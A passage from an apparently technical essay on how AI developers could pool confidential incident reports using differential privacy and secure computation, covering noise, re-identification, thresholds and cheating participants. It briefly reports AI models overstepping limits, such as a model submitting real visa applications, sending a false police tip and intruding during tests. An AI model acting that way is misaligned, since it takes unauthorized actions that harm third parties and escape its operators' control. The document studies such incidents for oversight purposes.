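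In this design, each organization adds enough noise to protect its records from all the others, which in the example pool is equivalent to tolerating four colluders. At incident level, the noise is then 3.0, or 6% of the total, which is low enough that the developers could do without trusting one another. At company level, the same protection raises the noise to 63.

However, their main reason doesn't carry over to incident reports. When hospitals or banks cooperate, privacy laws protect patients and customers, not the hospital or bank. In an incident pool, it is mostly the company that fears exposure. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, make the opposing case using a lender's default rate, which is commercially and legally sensitive even if nobody can identify any borrower. A developer's incident rate is similarly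 sensitive.

Incident-level privacy still has some value for a company, because the total would give little evidence to a plaintiff who alleges a particular break-in. The organization that suffered the break-in gets the same protection.

A compromise is also possible. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for US employment statistics, which pose a similar choice. Hiding only individual employees would reveal a large employer's size too precisely, while hiding a whole workplace as big as Disneyland would make the regional figures meaningless. The proposed method hides each business's exact value within a band of nearby values, which is wider in relative terms for small businesses and in absolute terms for large ones.

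A simplified version with a fixed band would work in the developers' existing protocol. If they set Δ to 5 and tolerate one colluder, the noise is about 8, or 15% of the total. The developer with 20 incidents could plausibly claim to have had 15, because an observer could become at most 73% sure that it had 20, the same limit that otherwise applies to one incident. It couldn't plausibly claim to have had none, because an observer could become 98% sure that it had 20. Incident-level privacy with ε = 0.2 adds the same noise, but a band of five incidents is much easier to explain to a company's lawyers.

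Developers could find it difficult to agree on the width of the band. One with 3 incidents would probably prefer an accurate total, while one with 20 would want a wide band. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people involved in federated learning between organizations, mostly in health care and finance. They found that projects most often fail in negotiations over issues such as privacy, cost and incentives. The developers would at least have to agree on the band before counting their incidents, since a company that argued for a wide one afterwards would reveal that it had many.

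## When a report identifies the developer that filed it

If a pool publishes more than counts, an incident report can identify the company that filed it even without the company's name. An unusual combination of coded fields may fit only one company, the free text may reveal who wrote it, or the reader may already know something about the incident.

### Twenty visa applications

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude had done things it shouldn't have. In one, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved and gave less detail than usual, partly because they had asked not to be named.

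One of the names became public anyway. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported the same day, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the State Department's public website, according to a department official. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

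Suppose Anthropic had reported these incidents to a five-member pool when it discovered them in late September, and the pool showed members each report as a row of coded fields. The row might have read "test, form submission, government website, 20 actions, May and August, no harm."

A rival that checked its own logs could have ruled itself out, leaving four candidates. Three rivals that shared their results would have narrowed the list to two. Anyone who had worked on the practice form would probably have recognized the case immediately.

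The State Department could have learned the most because it already had the 20 applications, although it may not have known that an AI model sent them. If the row had reached the department, its staff could have searched for incomplete applications from those months and perhaps traced them to Anthropic.

A journalist with a leaked copy would have learned little until October 9. After that, the journalist could have used the number 20 and the two months to match the row to Anthropic, and would then have known that its other fields also described Anthropic, such as how long the company took to notice. Anthropic couldn't have taken the row back from people who had already seen it.

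A noisy count would have been much safer, because at ε = 1 it could have raised an observer's belief in the incident from 50% to at most 73%. But other developers would not have learned to check what their models do when a practice form fails to load.

### Crossing off the known cases

Rows also become easier to identify as companies disclose incidents publicly. Anthropic announced three intrusions in July. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the January case, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

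Suppose a pool with five members had listed 11 unnamed intrusions (an invented number) during a contractor's tests. By mid-September, a reader could have used public disclosures to attribute four to Anthropic, three to Google, and one each to Meta and OpenAI. If those disclosures were complete, the remaining two intrusions would belong to the fifth member, which had announced nothing.

Incomplete disclosures can lead readers to suspect the wrong company. If the January intrusion had been on the list in August, a reader who assumed Anthropic had only the three cases it had disclosed would have blamed a competitor for the fourth. The competitor could have cleared itself only by revealing its own record. In September, Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe, which made its own cases easier to subtract from the list.

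A noisy total reveals much less. If the pool had published only a noisy total of 11, with ε = 1 and protection against one colluder, subtracting the nine known cases would leave 2, give or take 3. A reader couldn't tell whether the fifth member had several incidents or none.

Developers don't control all of the disclosures, because testers can also announce figures for individual companies. According to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 122 test runs and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

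The US government may also force developers to make more incidents public. After the visa incident, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, and it told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public. Curi and colleagues note that the White House didn't explain in the statement how the government would enforce this. If the government does enforce it, some incidents in a pool might stay confidential for only a few days.

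### How many coded fields are too many

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should report when someone compromises an AI agent. They recommend that standardized reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. They give VERIS, an existing scheme for coding security incidents, as an example. If the categories are too narrow, rare combinations either identify the reporter or disappear when the publisher adds noise and suppresses small counts.

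This is expert opinion that Pustozerova and colleagues didn't test on real reports, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a pool has 40 reports, every field has four options, and all combinations are equally likely.

| Coded fields | Possible combinations | Chance that a report's combination is unique |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8% |
| 3 | 64 | 54% |
| 4 | 256 | 86% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 96% |

In practice some combinations are more common than others, so routine incidents are harder to single out and unusual ones are easier. A reader who knows the few facts that make a row unique can find that report and read the rest of it, though a unique row doesn't identify anyone by itself.

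Dates alone may identify the developer. Hoefer describes another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Few other incidents are likely to share all three dates.

A five-field form is also very short for an incident involving an AI agent. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to record the agent's messages, reasoning, memory, tools, permissions, degree of autonomy and communication with other agents. They distinguish between the evidence a company should keep and the part it should disclose, and suggest different levels of detail for public reports, attempts to reproduce an incident, and court cases. How much to disclose in each case is still an open question.

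Coarse categories give developers less information about what went wrong. Recent US guidance, as Hoefer summarizes it, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. That category could cover both the visa applications and the false police tip. It would collect reports faster than a category for government forms, but a developer that saw the count rise would have little idea what to look for.

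### Why a release threshold drops new kinds of incident

Noise also adds false incidents to a detailed table. With 1,024 cells and 40 reports, about 985 cells are empty, and at ε = 1 the noise makes roughly 265 of them appear to contain at least one incident. A publisher can remove most of these by leaving out every cell whose noisy count is below a release threshold τ. If the developers agreed on the list of categories in advance, this step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the noise already protects the counts.

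A new kind of incident, however, may not fit any category on the list. The developers could put it under "other", which would lose almost all the detail, or let reports introduce new categories. But if "filed a visa application" appears in the table, everyone knows that someone reported such a case, even if the count is noisy.

A private histogram with a release threshold avoids this. The procedure groups the reports by category, adds noise to the count of each category that appears, and publishes a category's name and count only if the noisy count reaches τ. The threshold has to be high enough that a category with a single report gets through with a probability of at most δ. For one draw r of geometric noise, with q = e^(−ε), this means

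$$\Pr(1+r\ge\tau)=\frac{q^{\tau-1}}{1+q}\le\delta$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the lowest threshold that works is 15.

| Reports in the category | Chance that the category appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | less than one in a million |
| 5 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

At most two categories in a pool of 40 reports could reach that threshold. Raising ε to 3 lowers the threshold to 6, and keeping ε at 1 but allowing a δ of 0.001 lowers it to 8. With either change, a category with one report almost never appears.

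A cleverer procedure can't fix this. Let S be the set of all published results that mention visa applications, and suppose the category never appears unless somebody reports such a case. If D contains one report of this kind and D′ contains none, the definition of differential privacy gives

$$\Pr(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta=\delta$$

Applying the same step repeatedly shows that a category with k reports can appear with a probability of at most

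$$\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 26% for 13 reports and 70% for 14. A threshold of 15 is therefore close to the best any method can achieve.

This is a serious limitation for a safety database, because the first report of a new failure is often the most valuable. Other developers aren't yet looking for the problem, as Anthropic wasn't before OpenAI's announcement in July.

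Counting the 20 visa applications separately would get the category past the threshold, but the noise would then hide only a single application instead of the whole incident.

New categories are also hard to combine with the distributed protocol. The zero-sum masks work only if every developer submits a number for the same cell, so a developer can't add a category without telling the others the category's name. They would also see the noisy count before anyone applied the threshold. To avoid both problems, the developers would need a secure computation that groups the reports, adds the noise and checks the threshold before revealing any results. Five companies could probably run one, but it would be much more complicated than adding up encrypted numbers.

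### What free text gives away

A developer could attach a short description to its count, but noise on the count would not protect the description. If the pool publishes a particular paragraph whenever it receives a certain report, and never otherwise, it can satisfy differential privacy only with δ = 1, which provides no protection.

The details that make an incident report most useful also reveal the most about the developer that filed it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that finding the cause of an incident can require activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. They point out that voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works.

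Demanding detailed reports may even encourage attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system only because the resulting incident report will disclose confidential information.

In a small pool, a reader needs very little evidence to identify the author. Suppose a reader thinks each of five developers is equally likely to have filed a report, then notices a detail, such as the name of an internal tool, that is four times as likely to appear in one developer's reports as in any other's. The probability that this developer filed the report rises from 20% to 50%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%. With 10,000 possible authors, the same three clues would raise it only to about 0.6%.

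Style can also provide clues. An AI incident report may contain the model's words as well as the engineer's, and models from different companies often write in recognizable ways. A rival could give a language model the report and each company's published incident posts, then ask which company probably wrote the report.

Redaction removes names, dates, web addresses and other obvious identifiers. Aviation bodies, for example, de-identify the reports they receive. A language model could also rewrite every report in the same plain style. Both steps would help against casual readers, but neither removes the facts of the incident, which often identify it. In the Irregular case, the most useful fact was the clash between a fictional company's name and a real web domain, and any developer that had used the test could have recognized it from that alone. A version without this detail would have been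 safer to share, but no one could have learned from it which test to stop using.

### Summaries and synthetic reports

The pool could instead publish a summary, with a formal privacy guarantee, of many reports. In private clustering, software converts each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar reports get similar lists. It then groups the reports and publishes a noisy average for each group. This suits the distributed protocol fairly well because averages are calculated from sums.

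The difficulty is that a useful average needs many reports. Suppose each embedding has 100 numbers and a length of 1, and eight reports describe the same failure. Their sum has a length of at most 8. Gaussian noise that gives ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ has a length of about 42, so the published average would bear little resemblance to the real one. The group would need about 400 reports for the noise to fall to a tenth of the signal, even if finding the groups used none of the privacy budget.

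The developers could take the groups from public incidents and count how many confidential reports fall into each. That needs much less noise, but it produces just another table of counts, with no place for a new kind of failure.

Differentially private synthetic text replaces the real reports with invented ones that share their general patterns. One approach trains a language model on the real reports and adds noise to each training update. Another generates a new report word by word. For each word, a language model makes a separate prediction from every real report, and the method combines these predictions, adding noise to hide the influence of any single one.

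Suppose the voting method is used on 40 reports to produce a 100-word text that satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ overall. By the conversion used earlier for Gaussian noise, the noise added to each vote tally would have a standard deviation of about 54, so even a unanimous vote of 40 could easily lose. Limiting the vote to words that are likely under the language model without the reports would make the text fluent, but most of its content would then come from the model rather than the reports.

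The argument about thresholds also applies to synthetic text. If a detail would appear in the text with probability p without a particular report, adding that report can raise the probability to at most e^ε p + δ. With ε = 1 and both p and δ at one in a million, that limit is less than four in a million. Synthetic reports could be useful to a pool with thousands of similar incidents, but they can't reliably pass on a lesson that only one developer has learned.

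### When several developers report the same fault

The calculations for a single incident also assume that one developer's report reveals nothing about another's. That assumption fails when several developers share an attacker, a victim or a contractor, as four did with Irregular. Pustozerova and colleagues note that one agent can contain several AI models and other agents, so a single failure could also involve several developers' products.

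Suppose a reader knows that four developers use the same test and thinks there is a 50% chance that the test has a fault. If it does, each of the four reports one incident, and if it doesn't, none does. The two possible totals differ by 4, so with ε = 1 the published count can shift the odds between the two explanations by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The reader can then become 98% sure that a particular developer had an incident, compared with a limit of 73% when reports are unrelated.

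This doesn't break the formal guarantee, because each developer's own report contributes only a factor of e. If one of the four refused to join the pool, the other three reports could still make the reader 95% sure that it had the same problem, so it would gain little privacy by refusing.

Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, study a similar problem with hospitals. Several hospitals, or "silos", hold data on the same patient, and each publishes its own result with noise. Liu and Li ask how many results an adversary needs to pick out the patient from n people. They find that the number is of order

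$$\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The adversary usually fails with far fewer results and usually succeeds with far more. For a pool of AI developers, the "patient" could be the contractor or attacker behind a group of incidents.

Suppose there are ten possible contractors and each developer publishes one randomized yes-or-no answer. By the paper's formula for the information in one answer, the adversary would need around 21 developers at ε = 1, but only about five at ε = 3. These figures are rough because the theorem describes how the threshold grows with n and doesn't give precise results for small groups.

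The theorem also depends on assumptions that only partly fit a pool. Liu and Li assume that every silo adds its noise independently, as the developers would. They also assume that the silos don't communicate and that the adversary sees each result separately. Those assumptions would hold if five developers each posted a noisy count on a website, but with secure aggregation an observer sees only the sum. Liu and Li conclude that silos need to coordinate, because separate randomized answers can't prevent identification once there are enough of them.

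Liu and Li's other assumptions fit less well. They allow each silo only one record about the target, but all four intrusions that Anthropic assessed in September took place in tests built by the same partner. Liu and Li calculate that four records would multiply ε by four. They treat all candidates as equally likely, but a reader who follows the industry would suspect a few well-known testing firms first. They also assume that only the common target links the silos' results, but developers search their logs after hearing about a rival's incident, so their reports tend to arrive together. Liu and Li leave such correlated data to future work.

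Liu and Li also show that two results can together reveal information that neither reveals alone. For example, one silo holds a random bit, and the other holds the same bit, flipped if the secret is 1, so comparing the two gives the secret. With noise at ε = 1, the two published bits reveal only about 0.03 bits of information about the one-bit secret, so this is a minor concern for two developers.

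Hiding a shared contractor would take far more noise than hiding one incident. If Google's three victims count as three incidents, the four developers have disclosed nine intrusions from Irregular's tests. Protecting Irregular the way the pool protects a single incident would require a Δ of 9. Even a trusted curator would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 13, which is larger than the count of nine. Counting the shared fault only once would bring Δ back to 1, but the developers would first have to recognize that their reports described the same fault, and they can't compare reports when they see only a sum.

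## Developers that cheat, and noise that no developer knows

Colluding developers can learn a lot about their rivals without breaking any rules. A developer that breaks the rules can also weaken the others' protection, distort the total, or stop anyone from getting it.

### Leaving out the noise

Each developer draws its noise in private, so it could add none and submit its exact count. Fu and Wang treat this as equivalent to collusion in their 2024 benchmark. Suppose a pool of five developers is designed to tolerate two colluders. If two members share their noise and a third adds none, the actual ε for the other two rises from 1 to about 1.4.

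A developer has little reason to leave out its noise, because it can already subtract that noise from the published total to get the same figure. Leaving it out would also remove the only protection the developer would have if all four rivals colluded. A software bug therefore seems a more likely cause of missing noise than malice, and a higher collusion threshold protects against both.

The published total won't reveal the omission, because in the same pool one missing share lowers the standard deviation of the noise only from about 1.8 to 1.6. Fu and Wang propose running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test inside the secure computation to check whether the combined noise follows the right distribution. By the standard formula for that test, the pool would need roughly 2,000 noise values for an even chance of detecting one missing share. With 20 categories per quarter, collecting that many would take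 more than 25 years. The test is also slow. In the benchmark, adding up 4,096 noise values took 3 to 6 seconds without the test and 1,600 to 6,500 seconds with it.

Checking each developer separately works much better. An honest share is zero about 75% of the time, so an honest developer's 20 shares would all be zero only 0.3% of the time. A secure computation could flag an all-zero set after a single quarter. This check would catch a bug, but a deliberate cheat could avoid it by submitting a few small nonzero numbers.

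A developer could also add far too much noise and ruin the total, since nobody else sees the noise it drew. Or it could use the noise to lie about its count, because submitting "noise" of −3 has the same effect on the total as hiding three incidents.

### False counts

Shi and colleagues do not analyze false inputs, but suggest that participants could prove that their figures lie in a permitted range. Such a proof starts with a commitment, a piece of data that fixes a number without revealing it. To show that its count is between 0 and 31, a developer can commit to five binary digits. It then proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the count in its encrypted message. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that these claims are true. The noise needs a similar limit, or the developer could add the false amount to the noise instead.

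A range proof stops a developer from submitting −50 or 5,000, but a developer with 20 incidents can still submit 0, because 0 is a permitted answer. Fu and Wang note that if every answer must be 0 or 1, t dishonest participants can change a count by at most t. That is a small error among thousands of people, but two dishonest developers out of five could turn a count of 4 into 2.

Differential privacy also makes small lies hard to catch, because the noise that hides a reported incident from rivals hides an omitted one too. Suppose a test based on the published total wrongly flags an honest developer 5% of the time. At ε = 1, the same test will catch a developer that hid one incident at most 5% × e, or about 14%, of the time.

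A developer that lies about its count gets better information than everyone else. If it leaves out six incidents, it can add them back to the published total, while its rivals see a figure that is six too low. It therefore gets all the benefits of the pool without contributing. A developer could also invent incidents to make a problem look common across the industry.

The best defense is probably evidence that an auditor can check later. Each quarter, the developers could publish a commitment to their full list of incidents. If a victim or journalist later revealed an incident, the auditor could require the developer to open its commitment to show whether the incident was listed. This would deter developers from hiding incidents that outsiders might discover. It wouldn't show whether an omission was deliberate. Anthropic, for example, missed its January intrusion by accident in its first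 search. The scheme would also require developers to keep records that their lawyers might prefer to delete.

### Blocking or steering the total

With zero-sum masks, one missing message blocks the total. In the version without a separate aggregator, all messages are public, so the last developer to submit can use its own key to compute the sum of the others' noisy counts before it sends anything. If that sum is 14 and the developer wants the table to show 8, it can submit −6. If it can't steer the total, perhaps because of a range proof, it can still read the result and then refuse to submit.

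To prevent steering, all five developers should publish commitments to their messages before anyone reveals a message. The last developer can still refuse to reveal its message, but it can't change it, and everyone knows who refused. A contract could penalize refusing.

The other four could also start again with new keys, but they should reuse the noise they have already drawn. The absent developer can compute the first sum by itself, so fresh noise would give it two separate noisy sums of the same counts and weaken the others' privacy.

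In *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance*, Chan, Shi and Song avoid restarting by arranging the participants in a binary tree and running the basic protocol separately for every group in it. With eight participants, the groups are all eight, the two halves, the four pairs and each individual. If participant 5 is missing, the aggregator adds the totals for participants 1–4, participant 6 and participants 7–8.

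Each of n participants belongs to at most

$$K=\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor+1$$

groups, so its figure can enter K totals, and each total may use only ε/K of the privacy budget. When κ participants are missing and a fraction γ is honest, the error is of order

$$\frac{(\log n)^{1.5}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+1}{\gamma}}$$

apart from smaller factors. The scheme also needs a trusted dealer to hand out keys for every group.

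For five developers, the tree is worse than using no encryption. K is 3, and the groups are so small that every developer must add a full draw of noise to each total. At ε = 1, the noise in the final figure would have a standard deviation of 9.4. If the developers instead posted their noisy counts openly, the standard deviation would be 3.0, and a missing developer could never block the others.

It helps with much larger groups. In simulations with 10,000 participants, ε = 0.5 and nobody missing, Chan and colleagues report an error below 500 more than 99% of the time. If participants openly posted noisy figures instead, the corresponding 99% limit would be about 720.

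Newer protocols can handle absences without the tree's extra noise. As *DisAgg* explains, participants can give one another pieces of the data behind their masks, so that those who remain can reconstruct a missing mask. Alternatively, a small committee can receive pieces of every figure and add them up. Both methods fail if too many of the people holding the pieces collude.

### Planting reports to expose a rival

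False reports can also help a developer spy on a competitor. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows a database's release rules could submit carefully chosen reports and combine them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident. They call this a Sybil attack, a term that usually means using fake identities.

Suppose a pool publishes an exact count for every category with at least five reports and hides the rest. A developer suspects that a rival has had one incident involving visa applications. That single report would stay hidden, but the developer submits four false ones. If the category then appears with a count of 5, another developer has reported a real case. If the developer already knows that the other three companies had none, it knows the report came from its rival.

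Adding noise before applying the threshold limits what the attacker can learn. With the threshold of 15 calculated earlier for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the probabilities are:

| False reports planted | Category appears if the rival reported nothing | Category appears if the rival reported one incident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 13 | 10% | 27% |
| 14 | 27% | 73% |

An attacker who plants 14 reports and starts out 50% sure of the incident can become at most 73% sure. The limit is the same as for any other published count because the privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other report, including any it planted. But planting makes the attacker much more likely to reach that limit, since a lone report would otherwise almost never make the category appear.

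Capping each developer at five reports per category also helps. One attacker could then rarely get the category published, and would need two accomplices to plant 14 fake reports. The pool could instead count developers, so that each company adds at most one toward the threshold.

For the same reason, the pool should check who owns its members. A company that also controlled two startups in the pool would have three votes and could subtract three sets of noise. The pool should also refuse to republish a table after someone withdraws a report, because the difference between the versions could reveal information about that report that the first version hid.

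### Drawing the noise inside a secure computation

None of these defenses stops a developer from subtracting its own noise or sharing it with others. The developers can prevent this by drawing the noise jointly inside a secure computation, so that nobody learns any part of it.

They do this with secret sharing, calculating with pieces of everyone's inputs and combining the pieces only at the end, to reveal the noisy total. One protocol in Fu and Wang's benchmark, based on the 2006 proposal by Dwork and colleagues, builds the noise from coin flips:

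1. **Make random bits.** Each developer secretly submits a 0 or a 1, and the computation outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If just one developer chooses at random and keeps its choice secret, the others can't predict or influence the result. A developer that always submits 0 therefore does no harm.
2. **Turn them into biased coins.** To get a coin that lands heads with probability p, the computation reads a string of random bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is below p. The first digit that differs from p decides.
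3. **Build a number.** The computation flips one biased coin for each binary digit. The digit worth 2ⁱ is 1 with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{-2^i\varepsilon/\Delta}}{1+e^{-2^i\varepsilon/\Delta}}$$

For ε = Δ = 1, the binary digits worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 1 with probabilities of 27%, 12%, 1.8% and 0.03%. Together they produce the one-sided geometric distribution. The number 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so its probability is 0.27 × 0.88 × 0.018, or about 0.4%.

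The computation then has to allow for negative noise. A newer version in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) does this with two more coins. The first coin sets the noise to zero, with a probability of 46% in this example. If it doesn't, the second coin picks the sign, and the size of the noise is one more than the number from step 3.

Generating the noise for a table of incidents takes little time. In the 2024 benchmark, protocols secure against participants who break the rules took three parties about 0.2 seconds for each value of Gaussian noise, which requires more computation than geometric noise. The running time grew in proportion to the number of parties, so by extrapolation five parties would need about 7 seconds to generate the noise for 20 categories.

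Fu and Wang consider this method impractical for the millions of noise values that training a machine learning model can require. That probably explains why most of the 22 designs for private joint training surveyed in *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) have participants draw their own noise. A quarterly table needs so few values that the developers don't have to do the same.

The newer version is faster still because it flips all the coins in parallel. In tests with two parties on a simulated long-distance network, it was 217 to 706 times as fast as the older code using the same type of secret sharing.

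### What joint noise changes

Joint noise removes the √(n/h) multiplier. One draw of noise is enough, whether the developers want protection against one colluder or four. In a pool that tolerates four colluders, the chance that a category with two incidents appears empty falls from 29% to 10%.

The developers still have to choose a cryptographic threshold. Many efficient protocols need an honest majority, which in a pool of five means at most two colluders. Some need a larger honest share, such as the noise protocol in *Giskard* (2026), which is secure against participants who break the rules only if they make up less than a quarter of the pool, meaning at most one of five developers.

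Exceeding this threshold is much worse than exceeding the threshold for noise shares. If any three developers can reconstruct the secrets, three colluders can get every company's exact count, whereas separate noise shares would still leave some protection.

The newer protocol by Fu and Wang avoids this because it is secure even if all but one of the participants collude. Their proof assumes that colluders follow the protocol, but they say it can also run on software designed for participants who don't, which takes more preparation. If a court ordered four developers to hand over their data, as in the earlier example, the plaintiffs would still lack the fifth company's pieces and couldn't reconstruct the noise. Google would also gain nothing by reading Anthropic's pieces if another developer kept its own pieces secret.

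However, such a protocol needs every developer to finish. A developer that sees the result first could stop before the others get it, then ask for another attempt. If each attempt used fresh noise, that developer could average the results and cancel much of the noise. The pool should therefore reuse the original pieces of noise in any repeat, or skip that quarter.

Joint noise is also easy to implement badly. Fu and Wang found a flaw in six published designs that draw a standard noise value and then multiply it to the required size. For example, if whole-number noise is multiplied by 3, the noise added is always a multiple of 3. A published total of 16 could then come from a true total of 13 but not from 14, so someone who had narrowed the true total to those two would know it was 13. Fu and Wang attacked two of the systems, Orchard and DP-BREM+, and correctly guessed which of two datasets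 had produced the result almost every time. The public code for both also left out the noise protocol described in the paper, and Orchard's prototype added a single random bit instead. The developers can avoid the multiplication flaw by drawing whole-number noise of the right size directly, but they would still need outside experts to check the code.

*Differentially Private Selection from Secure Distributed Computing* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes a secure computation that adds noise to every count but reveals only which category has the highest result. This could make company-level privacy more useful. Suppose each of five developers answers yes or no for 20 categories, and all five have had incidents in the same category and no others. With this method at ε = 1 and jointly drawn noise, the pool would name the right category about half the time, compared with 5% for a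 random guess. Publishing all 20 counts, also with jointly drawn noise, would require noise of about 28 on each. But the pool would often be wrong even in this easiest possible case, and Damgård and colleagues designed their protocol for an honest majority whose members all follow the rules.

### Noise that is harder to subtract or fake

In *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy*, Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022) propose a more efficient way to stop colluders from subtracting noise. Each participant sends every other participant two masked noise values through a server that shuffles their order. The recipient adds one of them to its contribution without knowing the value, and the sender doesn't know which one the recipient chose. The sender later removes the mask from the total.

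In the experiment, 99 of 100 participants tried to work out the remaining participant's figure. Their estimates explained 89% of the variation in the true figure when participants drew their own noise, but at most 16% under the new scheme.

The benefit would be smaller for five developers. Independent noise partly cancels, so the noise left after four of them collude would typically be only twice as large, not four times as large as Byrd and colleagues' factor of n − 1 implies. The two values are also small whole numbers, so they often match, and then the choice between them hides nothing. If each is a one-fifth share of a geometric draw at ε = 1, they match about 70% of the time, usually because both are zero. The total would also be about as noisy as one that uses ordinary shares and tolerates four colluders. Byrd and colleagues leave dropouts to future work, and protecting against a server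 that colludes would require a secure shuffle that they didn't build.

Verifiable differential privacy deals with faked noise instead. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), a participant commits to its data and its random numbers before the server supplies more randomness. The participant then proves that it calculated its report from the committed values and the server's randomness. In a pool, the other four developers could take the server's role, so that a developer could neither leave out its noise nor choose a convenient value for it. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the two sides also generate the noise together, in committed form.

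Proofs could also guard against malicious software, which statistical tests might miss. *GPM* (2025) presents a way to plant undetectable backdoors in differential privacy. But a developer that proves it drew its noise correctly still knows what it drew, so the pool would still need the extra noise that guards against collusion. The proof also wouldn't show that the developer's count was true.

### The best option for five large companies

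The table compares the main options for ε = Δ = 1. The second column gives the standard deviation of the total noise, and the third gives the largest coalition for which the guarantee holds.

| Option | Noise | Colluders tolerated | If more developers collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts posted openly | 3.0 | 4 | Not possible |
| Encrypted counts with separate noise shares | 2.1 | 3 | Protection weakens |
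| Joint noise with an honest majority | 1.4 | 2 | Exact counts may leak |
| Joint noise that needs only one honest developer | 1.4 | 4 | Not possible |

Generating the noise jointly, with a method that needs only one honest developer, is the best choice for companies with this much money and expertise. It is the most accurate option, and no company has to judge how many of its rivals might collude. Its main weakness is that any member can stop the computation, but five companies with a contract can deal with that far more easily than thousands of phones could.

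If the developers don't want to build and audit such a system, they should consider posting noisy counts openly. The total would be about twice as noisy, but they could start almost immediately. There would also be no keys to steal and no protocol to block. Total noise of 3.0 would still be acceptable for large categories, but not for those with only two or three incidents.

Whichever option they choose, the developers should spend more effort on checking the reports than on reducing the noise. Moving from separate shares to joint noise cuts the typical error by less than one incident, while one developer can hide 20 incidents and still pass every cryptographic check.

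## What happened when firms pooled cyber-incident losses

Companies have already pooled confidential incident data without showing it to one another. They used SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), a platform MIT researchers built to add up firms' security failures and the money they lost to cyberattacks. SCRAM is the closest tested case to a pool of AI developers, and Clark and colleagues' example of a hundred firms resembled it. It encrypts what each firm submits but adds no noise to the totals.

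### Six companies and 49 incidents

*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot that calculated how many of six large companies had adopted each of 171 security measures, and how much money the companies had lost in 49 incidents through failures of particular measures.

MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* mentions seven companies and 50 incidents, but *Mind the Gap*, a later paper by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues from the same team, confirms that there were six companies. According to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which may be why the seventh is missing from the results.

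These companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that the researchers wanted firms with enough expertise to help design the questions and collect the answers. Each firm described its defenses and listed its losses from attacks over two years, along with the failures that led to each loss.

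Staff typed the data into computers with no network connection. The software encrypted the entries, and a central server added them up using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The result was also encrypted, and no one could read it until every company had applied its own secret key. Five colluding companies therefore couldn't decrypt the sixth's entries, though any company could have blocked the result by withholding its key.

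Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million: not stopping malware, letting attackers communicate over unauthorized ports (the numbered channels through which computers accept connections), and managing security logs badly. Yet every company said it already blocked unauthorized ports. This discrepancy was visible only because the companies were asked about their defenses as well as their losses. From the incident data alone, they would have seemed to need a defense they already had.

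The researchers knew that exact totals from such a small group could reveal the size of a single large loss. They planned to use a larger sample, which they expected to reduce this risk.

Getting that bigger sample was harder because many invited firms understandably wanted to see the first results before contributing. The researchers took this as a sign of interest. SCRAM could start with the willing firms, but if three of five AI developers wait, each of the remaining two can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from an exact total.

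### Growing to 83 municipalities

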